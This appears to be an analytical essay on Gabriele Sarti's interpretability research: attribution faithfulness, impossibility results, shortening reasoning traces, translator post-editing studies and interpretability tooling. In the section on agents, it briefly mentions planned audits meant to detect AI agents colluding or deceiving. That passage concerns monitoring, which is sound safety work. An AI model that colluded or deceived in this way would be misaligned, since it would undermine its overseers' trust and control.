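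The test used sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". Arora and colleagues kept the neurons with the highest scores, set the others to their average values, and measured how much of the preference remained. Suppose the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, and the preference disappears when every neuron is set to its average value. A circuit that keeps a preference of 3.8 points then has a faithfulness of 3.8 / 4 = 0.95.

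With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and ten backward passes. Arora and colleagues also improved the results by measuring neurons before the layer mixes their outputs, which alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They then used their method on the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution narrowed the network down to 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They tested the groups by turning the neurons' activity up or down. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Five groups changed the model's top answer when altered, but the "state" group did not.

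This is better evidence for Sarti's view than his arithmetic example, because attribution reduced a huge network to a few hypotheses that people could test, and one of them failed.

### How far do the objections reach?

Nanda considers false negatives worse than false positives in a method for generating hypotheses. A real patch can rule out a bad candidate, but researchers are unlikely to test a component that scored close to zero, so they may miss an important part of the model.

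In his experiments with GPT-2 Small, attribution patching agreed well with real patching for attention heads and most layer outputs. It did badly for the first feed-forward layer and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The method assumes that the output changes linearly, so it can fail when a patch is large, when the gradient is near zero at the starting point, or when two features matter only in combination.

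Nanda also expected the method to work "terribly" at the word embeddings, because a vocabulary consists of separate words with no smooth path from one to the next. Input attribution takes its gradients at the embeddings, so this objection applies even to Sarti's weaker claim. In tests by Edin and colleagues, GIM picked out important words far better than chance, which partly answers the objection. But neither GIM nor AttnLRP gives a separate score to combinations of words.

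Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the change in the output, and linear, meaning the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each model. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on game theory. For many kinds of model, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether it relies on a misleading feature.

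An invented example with a single input shows how this can happen. Two models output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first rises steadily, while the second climbs to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls. At x = 1, a complete method with a baseline of 0 must give x a score of 1 in both models, because the output changed by 1. But if both trends continue, a slightly larger x raises the first output and lowers the second. Running each model at x = 1.1 would show this difference, but the score doesn't.

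*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that simple scores fail on some extremely simple functions, even with only one group of correlated features. It calls their failure on very complex functions unsurprising. Its positive result for methods that score groups of features supports Sarti's suggestion to treat the words of a phrase together.

Sarti has accepted the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, at least in joint work. The 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues, of which he is the second author, describes integrated gradients and SHAP as "provably unreliable" at predicting how a model would behave if its input changed, and does not rebut the result. It adds that attribution methods disagree with each other and can be insensitive to changes in the model. Accepting the result is in some tension with his later remark to the students that an explanation is sufficient if it predicts behaviour well enough,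 because integrated gradients is not guaranteed to do so.

The theorems don't refute his weaker claim, because they show that these methods can fail, not that they usually do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly, as Sarti did when he replaced 6 with 7. If the question is already known and each run takes little compute, following this advice makes attribution mostly unnecessary. Attribution is most useful when there are too many possible tests to run them all.

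### Agents and reasoning traces

AI agents create this problem because they carry out tasks over many steps, using tools and reading the results. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, Sarti says he is developing audits that combine lightweight attribution with counterfactual testing. The audits are meant to find the steps where an agent made its important decisions, and to separate the influences of its training, the documents it retrieved and its external memory. He hopes this will help detect collusion and deception, but the statement gives no results.

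The plan needs attribution that takes little compute and is accurate on long inputs, which is still hard to get. At the March talk, an audience member said the gradient calculation for a project with thousands of documents was too big for the team's machine. Sarti suggested forward-only methods such as information flow routes, but conceded that these are "not very precise".

An experiment from the same talk would suit such an audit. A 20-billion-parameter open-weight model from OpenAI had to cross a grid to a goal in as few steps as possible. In one version the grid contained a key but no door, and the model still picked up the key in 17% of cases. Sarti suspects that it has learned from games that keys are worth collecting. People in the audience suggested applying attribution and replacing the key with another symbol, neither of which he had tried yet. If the key scored highly and the detours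 stopped once the symbol changed, his explanation would have much stronger support.

Sarti is also using attribution to shorten the reasoning models write out before they answer. In March he described unfinished work on this with collaborators in Italy, mostly using the same OpenAI model. They attribute the final answer to the tokens of the reasoning and keep only those with the highest scores, which leaves a string of disconnected words. They then give the model this string, along with its internal states for those words from the full reasoning. In most cases the model still reaches its original answer.

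This is weaker evidence than it seems that attribution had found the steps that matter, because in many examples one of the salient tokens was the answer itself, which the model could copy. Cutting the reasoning off just before the answer first appeared didn't solve the problem, because the remaining text might end with "23 plus 57 is". An audience member working on a similar project suggested excluding any step that gives away the answer on its own.

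The team's newer method works while the model is still reasoning. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, to predict which tokens will be salient. The model writes several possible continuations, and the method selects the one with the highest density of such tokens. Sarti reported an accuracy of about 85 to 90% for the probe, but did not say what share of tokens counts as salient. If the share were one in ten, a probe that labelled every token unimportant would be right 90% of the time. A comparison of how often the shorter and full versions of the reasoning produce correct answers would be more informative. Sarti found the early results promising, but as of March the team had not finished its evaluations.

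## Do tools built on model internals help the people who use AI systems?

Interpretability research has taught researchers much about language models, but Sarti argues in his dissertation that the findings rarely bring practical benefits to the models' users. He wants to judge methods by how they affect professionals' productivity, decisions and satisfaction at work. A method could pass every test of faithfulness and still not help these professionals, for instance because its scores take too long to read.

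Orgad, Barez and colleagues make a similar case in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 position paper. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people pursuing a goal outside interpretability to make decisions they otherwise wouldn't. In their view, the field lacks criteria for success more than it lacks methods, since researchers can publish a new method without showing any use for it. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who said they weren't actionable enough.

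Their standard is broader than Sarti's because it also counts developers who repair a model and policymakers who regulate it. It is also stricter, because they want methods to beat simpler alternatives such as prompting. One result in Sarti's dissertation falls short of that. He and his colleagues imitated the styles of individual literary translators by adjusting features inside a model, which worked about as well as putting sample translations in the prompt. The advantage was that the model no longer had to process a long prompt each time.

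### Why test on translators?

Many professional translators now post-edit, which means they correct a machine translation instead of starting from scratch. They are good subjects for Sarti's test because they already work with AI output every day, software can record each keystroke and pause, and other translators can judge the result. In *InDeep × NMT*, Sarti and Bisazza (2022) planned field studies of post-editing to measure both efficiency and enjoyment.

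For *DivEMT*, the first study, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) had 18 professionals translate the same English texts into six languages, with three translators per language. They translated some texts from scratch and post-edited machine translations of others, produced by either Google Translate or mBART-50, an open model. Post-editing was faster in every language, but the gain ranged from 10% for Arabic with mBART-50 to 119% for Dutch with Google.

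Standard quality metrics were poor at predicting which languages would gain most. Google's score on BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human one, was highest in Vietnamese (45.1) and lowest in Dutch (29.1), yet Google raised productivity by only 32% in Vietnamese, the smallest gain of the six. BLEU scores aren't really comparable across languages, but Google's highest score on COMET, a metric that uses a trained model, was in Turkish, where the gain was just 34%. The metrics were better at predicting which system would help more within a language. In all six, Google scored higher than mBART-50 and translators worked faster with it.

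The translators' own impressions were also unreliable. Four of the 18 felt that post-editing had slowed them down, although the logs showed gains for everyone. DivEMT therefore supports measuring the effect on users directly, but it didn't test any interpretability tool.

### Highlighting likely errors

In the second study, *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether highlighting likely errors helps post-editors. They recruited 42 professionals for translation from English into Italian and Dutch. Six prepared one set of highlights, 24 did the main editing task and 12 judged the quality of the results. The texts were social media posts and biomedical abstracts translated by NLLB, an open model.

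The 24 post-editors worked in four groups, each with three people per language. One group saw no highlights. Another saw highlights on any passage that at least two of three earlier human translators had changed. The third group's highlights came from XCOMET, a large model that other researchers had trained on human annotations of errors.

The fourth group's highlights came from the translation model's own uncertainty. Sarti and colleagues ran the model ten times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and measured how much the probability of each word varied:

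uncertainty = variance of log P(word) over the ten runs

If a word has a probability of 0.9 in every run, the variance of its log probability is zero, so it gets no highlight. If the probability is 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.2 in the other half, the variance is about 0.57, and the word is a good candidate for checking. This method requires access to the translation model but no human annotations.

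### Speed, quality and missed errors

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Their speed depended more on the individual and the type of text. On biomedical texts, about two-thirds of the translators who had highlights were up to twice as slow with them as they later were without them. On social media posts, a similar share were up to three times faster with them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can fix an awkward phrase in a post within seconds.

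They also write that highlights made the Italian translators faster. But their regression gives positive coefficients for editing time, which would mean these translators slowed down. A slowdown would be less surprising, because Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without. Among Dutch translators, those with highlights changed about a third less.

Sarti and colleagues compared the highlights with edits by translators who never saw them, to find out whether the highlights marked real problems or just prompted people to edit. In Italian, these translators were 6 times as likely to edit text inside the human-based highlights as text outside them. The ratio was 3.5 for XCOMET, 2.75 for model uncertainty and 1.2 for random highlights. The ratios for Dutch were lower but in the same order. Highlights from all three sources therefore marked real problems,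 and the human-based ones were the most accurate.

Better highlights did not lead to clearly better translations. Post-editing raised quality in every group, and overall scores differed little between groups. The groups did differ on 13 serious errors that Sarti and colleagues had planted in the texts, such as a missing "not" or a wrong number.

| Source of highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
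|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| Human corrections | 65% | 63% |
| XCOMET | 62% | 60% |
| Model uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

With highlights, the share of errors that translators left in the text fell from 56% to between 37% and 40%, so they missed roughly 30% fewer errors. Sarti summarises this as a "15-20% reduction in critical errors", but that figure is the rise in the share of errors corrected, which was 16 to 19 percentage points.

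This is the best evidence that highlights help, but it comes from only six translators per group, so a few careful people could account for much of the gap. The highlights also didn't help with every error. The uncertainty method marked where a negation was missing in both languages, but only two of the six translators who saw that highlight fixed the sentence, compared with three of the six without highlights.

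Translators generally rated the highlights as reasonably accurate but not useful, and most said they would have found the same errors anyway. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Only one translator with human-based highlights said they made the work faster and easier. Sarti accepts that the benefit came with more mental effort, though the study's evidence for this was indirect, drawn from comments and editing times.

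### What would a better signal add?

The uncertainty highlights marked every planted error, but they led to no more corrections of those errors than XCOMET's highlights, which missed over a third. Sarti and colleagues conclude that further gains in accuracy may not be what makes highlights useful. That is plausible, but with three translators per language in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from greater accuracy.

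The highlights also differ from the attribution methods in the earlier sections because they show where a translation may be wrong, not which source words led the model to write it. QE4PE is therefore evidence that information from a model can help users, but not that saliency scores can. Neither of the dissertation's user studies gave translators the output of Inseq or PECoRe. A direct test could show post-editors which earlier sentence led the model to choose "elle" and measure whether they then correct more wrong pronouns.

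The follow-up study *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared many more ways of detecting errors, testing 14 measures on three datasets that cover 12 translation directions. The table gives the average precision of some of these measures, which is higher when a measure ranks wrong words above correct ones. The first and third datasets count as errors the words that post-editors changed, while the second uses direct annotations.

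| Measure | DivEMT | WMT24 | QE4PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Variance with dropout | 0.47 | – | 0.26 |
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mean entropy of attention weights | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Gradient-based measure (BLOOD) | 0.34 | – | 0.17 |
| XCOMET, standard labels | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| XCOMET, confidence scores | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
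| Average human editor | – | – | 0.28 |

Entropy is high when probability is spread over many options. Of the measures that need no training on human labels, the two best use the model's output probabilities. Measures based on processing further inside the model did worse, and the gradient-based one was no better than chance. So the uncertainty highlights require access to the model, but their success depends little on the kind of internal analysis involved in Sarti's attribution work.

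Sarti says that variance with dropout matches the best supervised systems. That holds for XCOMET's standard labels, which mark a word as an error or not. When Sarti and colleagues instead used XCOMET's confidence in each error, it did clearly better than every unsupervised measure, and on the QE4PE data it also beat the average human editor. The translators in QE4PE saw only the standard labels, so nobody has yet tested the confidence scores on them.

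### Do explanations make people trust AI too much?

Highlights could also do harm if translators assume that all unhighlighted text is correct. Sarti and colleagues warn of this because XCOMET's standard labels miss so much. On the Italian part of DivEMT, the labels covered only 26% to 32% of the words that post-editors had changed.

QE4PE contains one possible case of over-trust. All six translators without highlights corrected a planted error that added something to the text, but only three of the six with XCOMET's highlights did. XCOMET had missed the error in both languages. One error is too little to establish over-trust, and some translators said that missed errors had led them to ignore the highlights and check every sentence. The translators were also professionals who knew both languages. The greater concern in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*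 (2025) is people who can't judge a translation themselves, who may trust a bad one or avoid a tool that would help them.

Research on explanations in general has mixed findings. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which explanations helped people trust language models to the right degree, and others in which they led people to trust the models too much. It also cites evidence that users of saliency maps treat highlighted regions as causes even when the model doesn't rely on them, and that machine learning practitioners draw conclusions the methods can't support. Most of this evidence comes from applications other than language models.

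The risk is probably greater for attribution than for error highlights. A translator can check a highlighted word against the source text, but a user who sees a high score for "table" has no comparable way to check whether the word influenced the model, and may believe the score just because it is plausible.

### Tools for researchers, and the gap they should close

Since moving to Northeastern, Sarti has worked mainly on tools for researchers and teachers. In his March talk, he described evaluation and interpretability as two worlds that "don't talk much these days". Behavioural evaluations run a model on large datasets and record its answers, but they don't show which components caused a failure. Interpretability methods can look for those components, but some, such as activation patching, need too much computation to run on a whole evaluation.

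Sarti wants researchers to first run an evaluation on a fast commercial service and convert the results to a shared format. They would then mark the places that need a closer look, such as the tokens just before and after a model's reasoning, and apply interpretability methods only there. PECoRe saves computation in much the same way. Sarti's approach would also suit his planned audits of AI agents. In March it was still a plan, and he gave no results.

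Part of the software already exists. NNsight, the basic library of the National Deep Inference Fabric, gives researchers detailed control over a model's internal states, but the names of those states vary between models. For example, the list of layers is called "transformer.h" in GPT-2 and "model.layers" in Llama. Dumas (2025) introduced *nnterp*, a library that gives these states the same names in more than 50 model variants, so researchers can write an experiment once and run it on all of them. The Fabric has since adopted nnterp, and Sarti is adding simple commands for whole methods such as patching.

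Workbench, a website that Sarti and his colleagues are building, requires no code. Users can patch a model by dragging an arrow from one internal state to another, and Sarti has done this with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama. He expects teachers and researchers from outside machine learning to use Workbench.

An audience member asked why anyone should build such tools if coding agents will soon write most research code. A researcher could just ask an agent for a patching experiment, or for a custom interface to run it. Someone else added that companies are already asking whether they still need to buy software that agents could write for them.

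Sarti mainly replied that researchers need shared standards. If everyone builds their own tools, evaluation results may not fit the interpretability software. He also said that Workbench would be useful for teaching, and that he finds it quicker to try an idea by dragging arrows than by running code. He conceded that people with very specific needs may build their own demos on NNsight, and said he was "happy to be convinced otherwise". His team also publishes instructions that teach coding agents to use NNsight, so he expects agents to use at least part of the software.

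The argument from standards is the strongest of these, and an incident in the nnterp paper supports it. An update to a popular model library changed the form in which Qwen and Llama layers return their results. According to Dumas, this caused errors in many interpretability experiments without warning, but nnterp's automatic tests caught the change on the first day. An agent that writes new code for every experiment could make the same mistake and return a believable but wrong result. But agents can also use a tested library, so this is a better argument for nnterp than for a visual interface.

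The case for Workbench depends more on teaching, where the evidence is still limited. Sarti and his colleagues compared it with nnterp in one of Bau's classes, using the same charts in both tools. He reported that people found the charts intuitive, but he gave no figures and did not say whether they learned more.

Lincroft and colleagues ran a more formal test of PatchLens, a similar drag-and-drop tool that runs on the same servers. They gave PatchLens to 32 non-experts and gave another 29 an interactive tutorial on how language models are built. A knowledge test afterwards was inconclusive, but 21 of the PatchLens users wrote and ran their own prompts, compared with one person in the tutorial group. PatchLens users also reported less mental effort.

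Lincroft and colleagues ran an earlier workshop for 13 philosophy students, who worked in a Python notebook. The code got in their way, a problem that a coding agent could fix. But the students also struggled to turn a question into an experiment whose results would generalize. One student found signs of gender stereotypes in a model's middle layers but didn't know how to draw firm conclusions from them.
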